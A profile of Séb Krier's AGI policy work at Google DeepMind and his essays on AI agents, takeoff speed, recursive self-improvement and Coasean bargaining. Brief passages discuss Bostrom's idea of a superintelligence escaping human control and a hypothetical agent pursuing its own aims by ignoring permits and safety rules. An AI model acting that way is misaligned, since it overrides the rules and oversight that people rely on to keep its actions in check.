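# Séb Krier's AGI policy work at Google DeepMind and his public writing

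## Krier's path from law to Google DeepMind and what his job involves

Séb Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He focuses on frontier AI, the most capable models that companies have now or expect to have within a few years. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean a system that can do most of the mental tasks people typically do. Before joining Google DeepMind, he was a lawyer, a British government official and a researcher at Stanford University. He also writes about AGI in a personal capacity, in posts on X (formerly Twitter) and longer essays, which have a following among economists as well as people in the AI field.

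### From law to the Office for AI

Krier grew up speaking French. He studied law at King's College London and holds a master's degree in public administration from University College London. He started out at international law firms, including Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner and Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, according to *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, a biography from MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety and governance.

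Krier says he left law partly because of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, a 2026 episode of the economists Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, he said he began reading it in 2016 or 2017. He concluded that AI was going to be a big thing and that the field would need people who were not engineers. The book influences his views less today. Bostrom and others expected that it would be extremely hard to specify what people want in terms a machine could follow, and Krier thinks this has gone much better than he would have guessed a decade ago.

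In 2018 he joined the Office for Artificial Intelligence, where he became head of regulation. The Office was a joint unit of two British ministries, one for digital affairs and culture and one for business. FE News described its task as coordinating and overseeing the country's AI strategy with industry, universities and the voluntary sector. Alongside it, the government set up the AI Council, a committee of independent experts, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which looked for ways to keep AI development safe and ethical.

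Krier's best-documented project there is a review of how the British state could use AI, though the documents and his biographies do not quite match. *Séb Krier*, a biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, says he led "the world's first comprehensive review of AI in the public sector". The Chancellor announced a review in the October 2018 Budget. According to *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, by the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the two organisations led it jointly between November 2018 and April 2019 to find out where AI could have the most impact and where investment would pay off best.

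Ministers published the findings in June 2019, in the UK government's *Government Technology Innovation Strategy* (2019). The reviewers thought AI was promising for detecting fraud, finding patterns in large volumes of text, and automatically sorting incoming forms and enquiries. But departments often failed to recognise that they needed data engineers, who build the databases and processing systems, as well as data scientists, who analyse what is in them. Leaders needed a better grasp of what the technology could and could not do, and the teams building services wanted more specific guidance. The June 2019 guide was the response to that last request. It covers how to judge whether AI suits a given need and how to introduce it fairly and safely. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, helped with the part on ethics.

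The government's account of the review names three ministers and no officials. Krier's absence proves little, since British civil servants are rarely credited by name, and the review's dates fit his time at the Office. It seems likely that he ran the Office's side of a joint project. The "world's first" claim is harder to support. The UK government's press release at the time, *Minister sets out plan for new technologies to transform public services*, calls the guide a first, for bringing together research on how public bodies were already using AI. The biography offers no survey of other countries, which would be needed to show that none had done a comparable review.

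The Knight Institute also credits Krier with designing policy on the oversight of automated decision-making and representing Britain at the OECD, the World Economic Forum and other international bodies. The Office has since become part of a directorate in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page. In July 2026, the Prime Minister split up that department and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

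After leaving government, Krier advised various states and organisations on AI policy, then became a senior technology policy researcher at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The biographies give no dates for his time at Stanford or his arrival at Google DeepMind.

### The job at Google DeepMind

Sources describe Krier's role differently. The Knight Institute writes that he "leads policy development and strategy" at Google DeepMind, which could suggest that he heads the whole function. MATS calls him "Policy Development & Strategy Manager", a more modest post. The Foresight Institute's *Séb Krier* lists him as "Frontier Policy Development Lead", and Benzell and Fradkin introduced him as policy lead for AGI. In *Sébastien Krier*, an earlier podcast interview, Faggella said only that he works in policy development and strategy. The biographies are undated, so the differences may reflect promotions,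 a reorganisation or loose wording. All the descriptions fit a senior person who develops policy positions on advanced AI, but none shows that he decides the company's policy.

Krier gave the fullest public account of the work to Benzell and Fradkin. He and his colleagues plan part of it themselves. They pick questions they expect to become important, such as AI agents (systems that act on a person's behalf), legal liability, cybersecurity and biosecurity, then research them and coordinate across the company. The rest is responding to outside developments as they happen, whatever else the team had planned. Krier's examples were SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices, and the debate over pre-emption, which is about whether federal law should override state AI laws.

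One planned question concerns liability for AI agents. If an agent acted for a customer and something went wrong, Krier's team would ask what existing law prescribes, who would be responsible and which facts would affect the answer. Because he works on the frontier side of the company, he looks about five years ahead and has to reason about agents more capable than those now on sale. The work results in analysis, research and sometimes memos to executives. He also occasionally manages researchers.

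Fradkin asked how any of this work could be measured, given Google's emphasis on metrics. Krier replied that he does have targets, though they are less numerical, such as developing a consistent position on an issue within two or three months. This is harder than it sounds because lawyers, engineers and safety researchers may each have a different view of what a company should say about agents, and someone has to get them to agree. Krier described much of his day as translation. He explains the technical teams' work to the lawyers and takes other questions in the opposite direction. He said a great many of his meetings exist to pass information between groups, and joked that this may be why he is so interested in having AI agents bargain on people's behalf, the subject of his best-known essay.

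When his main tasks are done, he spends time with research teams on subjects he thinks others neglect, such as how several AI agents behave together. He has co-supervised MATS fellows on that topic with an OpenAI researcher.

This account of the job comes from Krier himself, on a podcast, and employees are limited in what they can disclose. Outsiders cannot see the memos or tell which company positions began with him and which he argued against. They also have a limited view of changes inside the firm. In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Whether and how the move affects Krier's post is not public.

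### Writing in a personal capacity

Benzell and Fradkin began their interview by noting that Krier was giving his own opinions, not DeepMind's. He likewise describes everything he publishes outside work as almost entirely separate from his job. He said he writes it out of personal interest and that the company has seemed fine with it so far. Google DeepMind has its own outlet for essays on AGI, the DeepMind Institute, whose contributors include the company's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg.

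Most of Krier's output is on X, which he estimates takes him one to two hours a day. His posts are often comic. In one that Benzell retold, a panel of cavemen discusses fire. The first says it is bad, the second says it is good, and the third wins wild applause for proposing to balance the upsides and downsides. Krier said he was getting very tired of that sort of discussion, although he admitted that he enjoys playing the wise centrist. He would like more private meetings where people who strongly disagree can argue politely.

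Krier publishes longer pieces as guest essays in other people's publications or in Technologik, his free newsletter. He describes it as "A place where I can write long things", according to Reletter's directory, which lists its issues as infrequent. A typical example is *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on what would and would not follow if AI systems sped up the development of better AI systems. At the end, Krier thanks eight people for comments, including Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who has also written for the DeepMind Institute.

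Krier writes in his own time about agents, institutions and the pace of AI, which are close to the subjects he works on at Google DeepMind, and colleagues read his drafts. His essays don't carry the company's authority, though, and it would be a mistake to read them as previews of its policy. They are generally optimistic about AI adoption, from which his employer gains. Readers can keep that interest in mind and still judge his arguments on their merits.

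Krier owes a good deal of the attention he gets from economists to Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. Krier had been reading the blog for about 15 years when his name began to appear there. He said most of his friends did not know why he was so pleased.

Krier's long readership also hints at his politics. He counts the George Mason economists and the online circle around them among his lasting influences, along with the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank he discovered in London while moving from a French-speaking world into an English-speaking one. Ten years ago, he said, he would have named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* as the book that influenced him most. In it, Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Krier had just described his own bias as classical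 liberal when Benzell asked whether a colleague who never washed had a right to smell. He half-jokingly invoked Mill's principle and sided with the colleague. Krier also draws on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and can't be collected by a central planner. He applies this idea to AI, and doubts that one giant model could ever hold enough information about everyone's local circumstances.

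### What he means by AGI and by an agent

Krier finds most definitions of AGI unsatisfactory. Many define it by a system's effect on the economy or society. He objects that whether AGI exists would then depend on things outside the machine. The same software would not count as AGI while a government banned it, but would qualify once the ban was lifted. Another proposed test is whether an AI can make a million dollars. Krier finds this an odd measure of human-level ability, since most humans never do so.

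Krier prefers a definition from Shane Legg, whom Google DeepMind (2025) lists as its Chief AGI Scientist. In Krier's paraphrase, AGI is an AI or a system that does most of the standard cognitive tasks people typically do. This definition concerns only what the system can do, and it sets a moderate bar because the comparison is with ordinary people rather than geniuses. It is also the lowest level on a scale that Legg describes in *The arrival of AGI* (2025), a podcast interview, which runs from "minimal AGI" to "full AGI". Google (2025) uses similar wording, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", but does not specify which humans. The words "or a system" in Krier's version allow several models and tools to meet the bar together when no single model would.

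By this standard Krier did not think AGI had arrived when he spoke to Benzell and Fradkin in 2026. He saw three main gaps:

- Models did not go on learning in the way a person does. A new employee is of little use on the first day and becomes more valuable as they pick up how the place works.
- They were poor at using ordinary software through its menus and buttons. An agent told to make a track in a music production program would generally struggle, he thought.
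- They recombined existing ideas well but did not come up with new concepts. Krier likes a test he heard on another podcast: could a model that knew only classical music and West African drumming invent jazz? He had also experimented with a language model trained on text from around the 1930s and found it tricky to get anything new out of it.

Fradkin disputed the third gap, creativity. He argued that a model asked for a poem will usually write a more entertaining one than a random person would, and that without an agreed measure of creativity, a critic can always raise the standard. Krier largely conceded this. He said that he has no strong test for creativity, and that the comparison may also be unfair because human creativity is the product of a whole culture, while AI systems have no culture of their own. The exchange also points to a weakness in Legg's definition of AGI, since "most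 cognitive tasks" can only be checked against a list of tasks, and two people with different lists can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Krier did not present any of the gaps as permanent. He suggested that better software around the models, or several models working together, might be enough to close the one in creativity.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf, for instance by searching, negotiating or buying. A system can do this while falling far short of AGI. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term already used in law and economics. Krier's simplest example is an agent that manages a calendar. It knows its principal's preferences and which meetings matter, talks to the other person's agent, and reports that it has moved the urgent meeting earlier and postponed the other until next week. An agent in this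 sense need not have aims of its own. Krier can imagine something being both an agent and a tool, and he thinks a system could in principle become extremely capable and still broadly do what its principal asks.

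## Why he expects many AI systems and no sudden takeoff

Under Krier's definition, several models and tools can together count as AGI, and he thinks AGI will probably come about that way. He expects a collection of models, software and products that plugs into existing companies and public bodies. In a November 2025 post, reproduced in the blog entry *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he rejected the idea of AI as a single entity, a "Sand God" (chips are made mostly of silicon, which comes from sand) that arrives at one moment. He also doubts that there will be a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within hours or days.

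### Cost, local knowledge and scaffolding

Krier expects many AI systems of different sizes to develop side by side, partly because that is what customers will pay for. He told Benzell and Fradkin that sending every small task to the largest and most expensive model is a waste, then admitted that he had recently asked Opus, one of Anthropic's top models, which electric toothbrush to buy. He expects people to use smaller models for most basic queries. He also expects models to use tools, since a large model can do arithmetic itself but calling a calculator is cheaper. He credits Eric Drexler, who in 2019 described advanced AI as a range of separate services, with anticipating much of this.

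The other part builds on Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered and much of it has never been written down. A model may handle contract law well but lack the information that a firm's biggest client always refuses one particular clause. Krier therefore emphasises scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, data, permissions and other models to work with. He sees a division of labour in which the model supplies general reasoning and a layer closer to the customer adapts it to the circumstances.

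Krier said a thin wrapper that makes a chatbot slightly better was never going to last. He expects scaffolds to survive if they handle private data, permissions, legal liability and users' preferences, or if they help many systems deal with each other, as a clearing house does for banks. These scaffolds will have to change as models improve, as a start-up reorganises itself when it grows. He does not expect complete decentralisation either. Walmart gains enormously from its size, and one big provider may serve a generic task best, but even Walmart depends on suppliers, local workers and inventory systems. Krier called all this one of his "hot takes" and said he was definitely not sure of it.

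Work can go to the cheapest system that can do it well only if somebody knows which system that is. Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan have experimented with language models that bid for jobs in an auction, and Benzell summed up one result as showing that current models judge their own abilities badly. Krier agreed that no such market existed yet and that people would have to build much of what it needs.

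### Markets, bureaucracies and machines

In the November post Krier grants that AI is alien, but only in the way that a stock market or the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, is alien. He took the comparison from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, whose *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) treats all three as inventions for processing more information than a human mind can. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, entries on a form or bits, and finds patterns in them. Each also misses whatever the inputs leave out, such as circumstances that don't fit the boxes on a form. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* makes a similar comparison, placing large models among the systems that let societies reorganise information and coordinate on a large scale.

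Krier finds this reassuring. People have lived with artificial information processors for centuries, and he expects AI mainly to amplify the markets and bureaucracies that already govern them. Danzig also expects this amplification, but he adds a warning that Krier's post leaves out. Societies developed controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, as those institutions themselves developed. Machine intelligence is spreading and operating so fast that Danzig expects people to have less time to reflect and react. His comparison supports Krier's view of what form AI will take well, but it doesn't show that change will be slow.

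### Would copies of one AI need to trade?

The most direct criticism of this view is *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, published on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. It argues against another of Krier's posts, in which he wrote that most innovations come from cooperation and competition between people, and that most of AI's value will come from products.

The essay's author replies that making good products and scaffolds is itself a skill that a truly general intelligence could learn. The author also cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that methods that use more computing power tend to beat those that rely on built-in human expertise. Companies keep announcing specialised medical or legal systems that outdo the frontier models, and a few months later the next frontier model overtakes them.

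The author's deeper objection is that copies of an AI might have no reason to trade with each other. People need prices, contracts and property because they can't merge their minds and can only pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly. Copies of an AI might share weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If one copy mastered contract law, it could transfer that skill directly to the others.

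Several commenters thought this made sharing sound too easy. If each copy keeps learning by changing its own weights, the copies will diverge, and what one has learned may not transfer to another. Copies could exchange text instead, but the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, eventually fills up. The author answered that a summary would usually be enough. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, so there can't be all that much job-specific knowledge.

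Krier addresses some of this on the podcast. He accepts the bitter lesson to the extent that nobody should build a fixed set of rules around a model and expect them to last. But he still doubts that a single model would be enough, because of Hayek's point.

The critique is strong against specialised models. If one frontier model is better than every specialist at both medicine and law, the main reason to buy a specialist is that it costs less. The critique is much weaker against separate agents. Suppose a buyer and a seller both use copies of the same model. The copies might be able to merge, but the buyer does not want the seller to learn the highest price she would pay. Hospitals, banks and competing firms also have reasons, some of them legal, to keep their data apart, and one commenter made a related point about companies' internal documents and secrets. As long as agents work for people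 or organisations with different interests, they will have something to bargain over, however similar the agents are inside. The single "hivemind" that the critic predicts would require either those people and organisations to pool their affairs or the AIs to stop working for them.

Fradkin objected that most people who use agents seemed to rely on either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and that these two scaffolds seemed good enough. Krier replied that this was true of software engineers and other heavy users, but probably not of most legal departments. He added that both products are themselves elaborate scaffolds that run several sub-agents and call outside tools.

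Later developments partly support both of them. *Fragments* (2026), a set of notes on Martin Fowler's website, describes two retreats that the consultancy Thoughtworks held on the future of software. At the first, early in 2026, nobody had heard of "harness engineering", which means building scaffolds. By July it had a whole session. Much of the discussion was about choosing what information to give a model, and one participant kept the file of instructions for agents under 200 lines. That suggests local knowledge does matter, as Krier says, but also that a short text file inside a standard product can sometimes hold enough of it. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* counts anything that turns text into text as a language model, including a neural network together with its scaffold. Its author has also proposed a scaffold meant to work for any task. If general-purpose scaffolds prevail, Krier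 would be right that scaffolding lasts, but it would depend less on local knowledge than he expects.

### Better models and a changed economy

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on Technologik, Krier complains that people conflate the claim that models will improve faster with the claim that the economy and society will change just as quickly. He accepts much of the first claim. Developers already use AI to filter data, write code and set up experiments, and he expects each step up in capability to take less time, but he sees four limits.

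The first limit on a sudden takeoff is money. Training a frontier model takes enormous capital and computing power even if AI does most of the work, and investors will eventually want a return. Krier quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that a company could go bankrupt if it buys a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year too early. The second limit is human time. When AI has taken over 95% of a process, the last 5%, whether taste, creativity or bureaucracy, can hold up the rest.

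Third, developers need people to use their models. Sales pay for training, and real-world use provides data and shows where a model is weak. Finally, returns may diminish within any one approach to AI. Krier thinks current systems are best at exploiting an existing approach, especially where they get quick and clear feedback, and he is less sure that they can invent a new one. He grants that AI might get past this limit through self-improvement. He expects some of that within a decade, at first through researchers and agents working together on problems that neither could solve alone.

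These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but Krier puts no numbers on them, which matters because cutting a hundredfold acceleration to fiftyfold would change very little. In a July 2026 note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a more formal treatment, a paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. The note is listed in the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

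### How much the last 5% slows things down

Krier's point about the last 5% is easy to work out. Suppose that developing a new model takes 100 weeks, and AI can take over 95 of them. If it does that work ten times faster, its share takes 9.5 weeks. Adding the 5 weeks of human work gives 14.5 weeks, so the whole project goes about 6.9 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the 5 human weeks would remain and the speed-up would be 20 times. Computer engineers know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

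speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI takes over and *k* is how many times faster it does that share.

So the work left to humans does limit the speed-up, but the limit can be very high. At 20 times the old pace, ten years of progress would take six months. The limit also rises as the human share shrinks. Going from 95% to 99% automation removes four fifths of the remaining human work, so if AI did its share instantly, the project would go 100 times faster than the old pace instead of 20.

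The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the human part stays the same length. The human part could grow if people have to check far more output, or shrink if they find a way to drop a step. As an example of dropping a step, Krier cites Indian drug companies that got around the slow Western research process in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines. He notes that even this took years of trial and dealings with regulators.

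Anthropic is a real example of one part of the work speeding up more than the whole. It reported that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies researchers are more than twice as productive. In the simple formula, an eightfold speed-up of coding would double the overall pace if coding had taken up about 57% of the work. This is only a rough guide, since the amount of useful code may not have grown eightfold. Direct estimates are no more certain. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of around four times at Anthropic and around two times in its own study, and notes that both reports come with strong cautions.

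### Agents that trade with agents

Krier expects the wider economy to change more slowly than AI models. Companies have to fit AI into old computer systems, comply with regulations and fight court cases, and people need time to adjust. He thinks AI researchers tend to dismiss these obstacles with a remark about competitive pressure.

Krier thinks an economy in which machines build data centres and robots for other machines could grow very fast without waiting for consumers, so his argument against a sudden takeoff doesn't depend on slow consumer demand. In his example, someone tells an AI system to invent a cure for Alzheimer's disease and mass-produce it. The agent running the research needs 100 times more computing power, so it pays a second agent to build a data centre. The second pays a third to mine silicon, copper and steel, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor to power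 the mining equipment. Trillions of dollars change hands, and 99.9% of the activity is between agents.

Krier argues that the work AI systems do begins with a human goal, which ties it to the human world. A cure has to work in human bodies. Somebody has to get permits, connect a reactor to a grid and decide how much risk is acceptable. He therefore expects a greatly accelerated industrial revolution, but not an overnight break with the past.

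The argument depends on Krier's stated assumption that AI systems will keep following instructions. If they do, he writes, "there are no runaway scenarios". An agent that pursued its own aims might ignore the permits and safety rules that slow the others down. He adds that alignment need not be perfect. He notes that human economies have always had agents who serve their principals imperfectly, and have managed them with incentives and monitoring.

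Even with that assumption, a human goal at the start does not by itself slow anything. One sentence from a person could set off decades of very fast activity. Biology, construction and law slow the Alzheimer's project, and by how much is an empirical question. Some of the delay may be paperwork, which agents could get through quickly.

Krier pointed out to Benzell and Fradkin that a hard takeoff originally meant a change within hours or days, which even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, does not predict. Rejecting a takeoff that fast is therefore fairly safe. His essay makes a riskier claim, that the wider economy will not enter a super-exponential takeoff, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, before the end of this decade.

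### What would change his mind, and what has happened since

Fradkin asked what would show Krier that he was wrong, and Krier gave two signs. The first was AI making remarkable inventions by 2030 across many fields, beyond "perhaps math and coding", with extremely fast adoption and whole businesses working in new ways. The second was leading laboratories needing far fewer researchers to produce much better models. (The transcript dates the second sign to 2037, though Fradkin had asked about 2027.) Krier stressed that he expects all of this to some degree, but over a longer period.

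Models have improved faster than his point about diminishing returns might suggest. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In November, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pretraining still yields gains.

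That does not show that AI caused the acceleration. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years before fixing the problem and applying two years of ordinary human research at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own falling loss curve but noted that loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. The figures count against the view that diminishing returns had already set in, but they are weaker evidence that AI is improving itself.

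Laboratories describe the effect of AI on their own research differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that handing a growing share of development to AI is speeding up the company's work, though AI can't yet design its own successor unaided. Krier's employer, Google DeepMind, was more reserved in October 2026. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as one would expect from Krier's point about human time. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*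 (2026). Either the situation changed within weeks or the two statements use different standards, since a company can get real help from AI in every project while its overall rate of progress stays on trend.

Krier's doubts about new concepts have fared worse. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community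 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof does not meet Krier's first sign, since he set mathematics aside, and the partnership looks much like the one he predicted between researchers and agents. But the proof makes it hard to argue that AI can only exploit ideas people already have. A sceptic could say that Claude recombined known techniques on a vast scale, since the computer check confirms that the steps are valid but does not measure their originality. Yet mathematicians had the same techniques and had not found the proof. The sceptic would have to explain what a genuinely new concept would look like, and Krier had told Fradkin that he has no strong test for that.

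The economy, on the other hand, looks much as he expected. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Furman noted that most of the money goes on imports, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This supports Krier's view that better models do not by themselves change the economy. It does not yet rule out a fast takeoff, because many people who expect one also expect AI research to speed up before the rest of the economy. Rapid adoption across many industries before 2030 would be strong evidence against his view.

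## Using AI agents to bargain instead of imposing blanket rules

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that personal AI agents could settle many everyday conflicts over noise, traffic, pollution and building through private deals, where governments now set one rule for everybody. He told Benzell and Fradkin that the essay was mostly aspirational and that cheap negotiation at scale was a big assumption.

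### Coase's argument and the cost of making a deal

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone who had no say in the activity causing it. The standard example is factory smoke, which dirties the neighbours' air while the owner gets the profit. The usual remedies are a ban, a limit or a tax.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this way of thinking considers harm to only one side. Smoke harms the neighbours, but stopping it harms the factory, so someone has to decide which harm to allow. Suppose the smoke does $100,000 of damage a year and a filter costs $60,000 a year. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory will fit the filter, because that is cheaper than compensating them. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the neighbours will gain by paying it between $60,000 and $100,000 a year to fit one. The air ends up clean in both cases,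 but who pays for the filter depends on who holds the legal right.

That assumes the deal itself costs nothing. In practice, the neighbours face what economists call transaction costs, because they have to find each other, agree on what each will pay, negotiate with the factory and check that it runs the filter. If the factory has the right to emit smoke and these costs come to more than $40,000 a year, the neighbours are better off putting up with the smoke. Medema (2020) notes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase never meant to offer a theorem, and that his discussion of negotiated solutions was "little more than a convenient fiction" for exposing errors in the standard theory.

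Krier also treats costless bargaining as a benchmark, but he thinks AI could bring the real world much closer to it. In his account, governments step in because millions of people can't cheaply find each other, state their terms and enforce a deal. Officials then apply one blunt rule without the local knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could collect. If AI agents cut the cost of a negotiation from $10,000 in legal fees to pennies in computing, people could settle conflicts that nobody currently bothers to negotiate.

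### The delivery truck and the clean-air fee

Krier imagines a parent whose child has asthma. The parent's agent therefore broadcasts a high price for diesel vehicles that enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this price with the cost of going another way as it plans the route. If the residents' fees total $3, the truck takes a detour that costs $2 in fuel and time, but pays the fees if the detour would cost $5. The money goes to the people who breathe the fumes. When a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, the residents' agents drop their prices to zero or below, because the other residents want her to get through.

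A ban would stop the $5 trip along with the $2 one. Krier saw something like this in London, where his neighbourhood closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. Under his scheme, a taxi driver could pay to cut through. To keep enforcement cheap, he suggests automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, and reputation systems, both backed by courts.

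He applies the same idea to health. An insurer's agent looks at what a customer eats and offers a lower premium if the customer's own agent discourages sugary purchases. A soft drink company's agent might respond with a discount on a healthier drink. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's site, where the essay appeared, pointed out that this gives the insurer access to dietary data. Krier hopes that cryptography will let agents communicate preferences without revealing the data behind them. Keeping data private seems easier for a street price than for an insurance premium, since an insurer can't price a diet without learning something about it.

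Krier would settle delivery routes by willingness to pay and questions of shared values, such as a neighbourhood's character, by equal votes. A price reflects how strongly people feel, but also how much money they have. Equal voting removes the effect of wealth, but gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate one. Krier says agents could switch between the two methods, but somebody has to classify each issue first, and his own essay shows how hard that is. He lists neighbourhood character as a matter for voting, then describes a developer buying homeowners' consent to put up an ugly building.

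### Who starts with the right

Two people can't bargain over noise until they know whether one has a right to make it or the other has a right to quiet. On the podcast, Krier discussed a rule against parties after 11 pm. He would keep the curfew but use it to mark when the right passes from the host to the neighbour. Before 11, a neighbour who wants quiet would have to pay the host to stop, while after 11 the host would have to pay the neighbour to carry on.

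In the factory example, the starting right affected only who paid, but with real people it can also change the outcome. Suppose continuing the party is worth $50 to the host. The neighbour is short of money and could offer at most $10 for quiet, but would want $60 to give it up. Before 11 the party continues because $10 won't persuade the host to stop, but after 11 it ends because the host won't pay $60. Economists call this a wealth effect, and because of it Medema limits the theorem to parties whose wealth does not constrain them.

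Krier concedes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory just to get cash. Even when money isn't tight, people tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He therefore calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them. He admits that this process is slow and often captured by special interests, but expects agents to improve it.

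If bargaining starts from existing law, people don't have to fight over every right first. But this creates a problem for Krier's best example. Today a truck can drive down most streets without paying the residents, so the parent of the asthmatic child would have to pay the haulage firm to keep it away. Haulage firms would then have a reason to plan routes past anxious parents. The clean-air fee works as Krier describes only after a government has given residents a right they don't have now.

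### Holdouts and the pooled offer

The developer's project needs every homeowner's consent, so any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes that the homeowners pool their agents in a club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software uses these figures to produce a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because overstating their minimum could make the deal fail and "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

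An example, with numbers that are not Krier's, shows where this goes wrong. Three owners would accept no less than $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 respectively, and the developer will pay up to $100,000 in total. Krier doesn't say how the software sets the common payment, so this example assumes that everyone gets the highest minimum anyone states, the lowest equal payment all three would accept.

| Third owner states | Each owner gets | Developer pays | Result |
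|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (honest) | $30,000 | $90,000 | Deal |
| $33,000 | $33,000 | $99,000 | Deal, and each owner gains $3,000 more |
| $34,000 | $34,000 | $102,000 | No deal |

If the first owner says $15,000 instead of $10,000, nothing changes, as Krier says. But the owner whose answer sets the price can gain by padding it. An honest answer would get the third owner $30,000, just enough to make selling worthwhile, so the third owner loses nothing if padding kills the deal. The other two would lose gains of $20,000 and $10,000.

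One remedy is to set the payment independently of the owners' answers and ask each owner to accept or refuse it. If a valuer picks $32,000 per owner, all three accept, and nobody can raise the price by exaggerating. But at $25,000 the third owner refuses, and at $35,000 the developer does. Either price would block a project that is worth $100,000 to the developer and would cost the owners only $60,000.

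Another remedy is to pay each owner the most they could have asked for without stopping the deal, given what the others said. The owners then have no reason to lie, because their answers don't affect their own payments. They would get $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, a total of $180,000, so someone other than the developer would have to provide at least $80,000.

Economists have proved that the difficulty is general. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without outside money. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1990 that when everyone has to consent, the chance of a deal can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the deal would benefit the group as a whole. This complicates Krier's hope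 that the agents of 10,000 residents could agree on a price for a factory's emissions almost instantly, because the obstacle in both proofs is private information, which faster communication does not remove.

Krier's further safeguard is a Harberger tax, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of the value they claim. He gives no rate, but at 2% a year, someone who claims that a $1 million home is worth $10 million would pay an extra $180,000 a year. That would discourage a long bluff. It would do less to discourage a short one, since a month of bluffing would cost only $15,000, and almost nothing to discourage slight exaggeration, since the third owner's extra $3,000 would cost $60 a year. The tax would also fall on owners who honestly report a high value because they love their homes.

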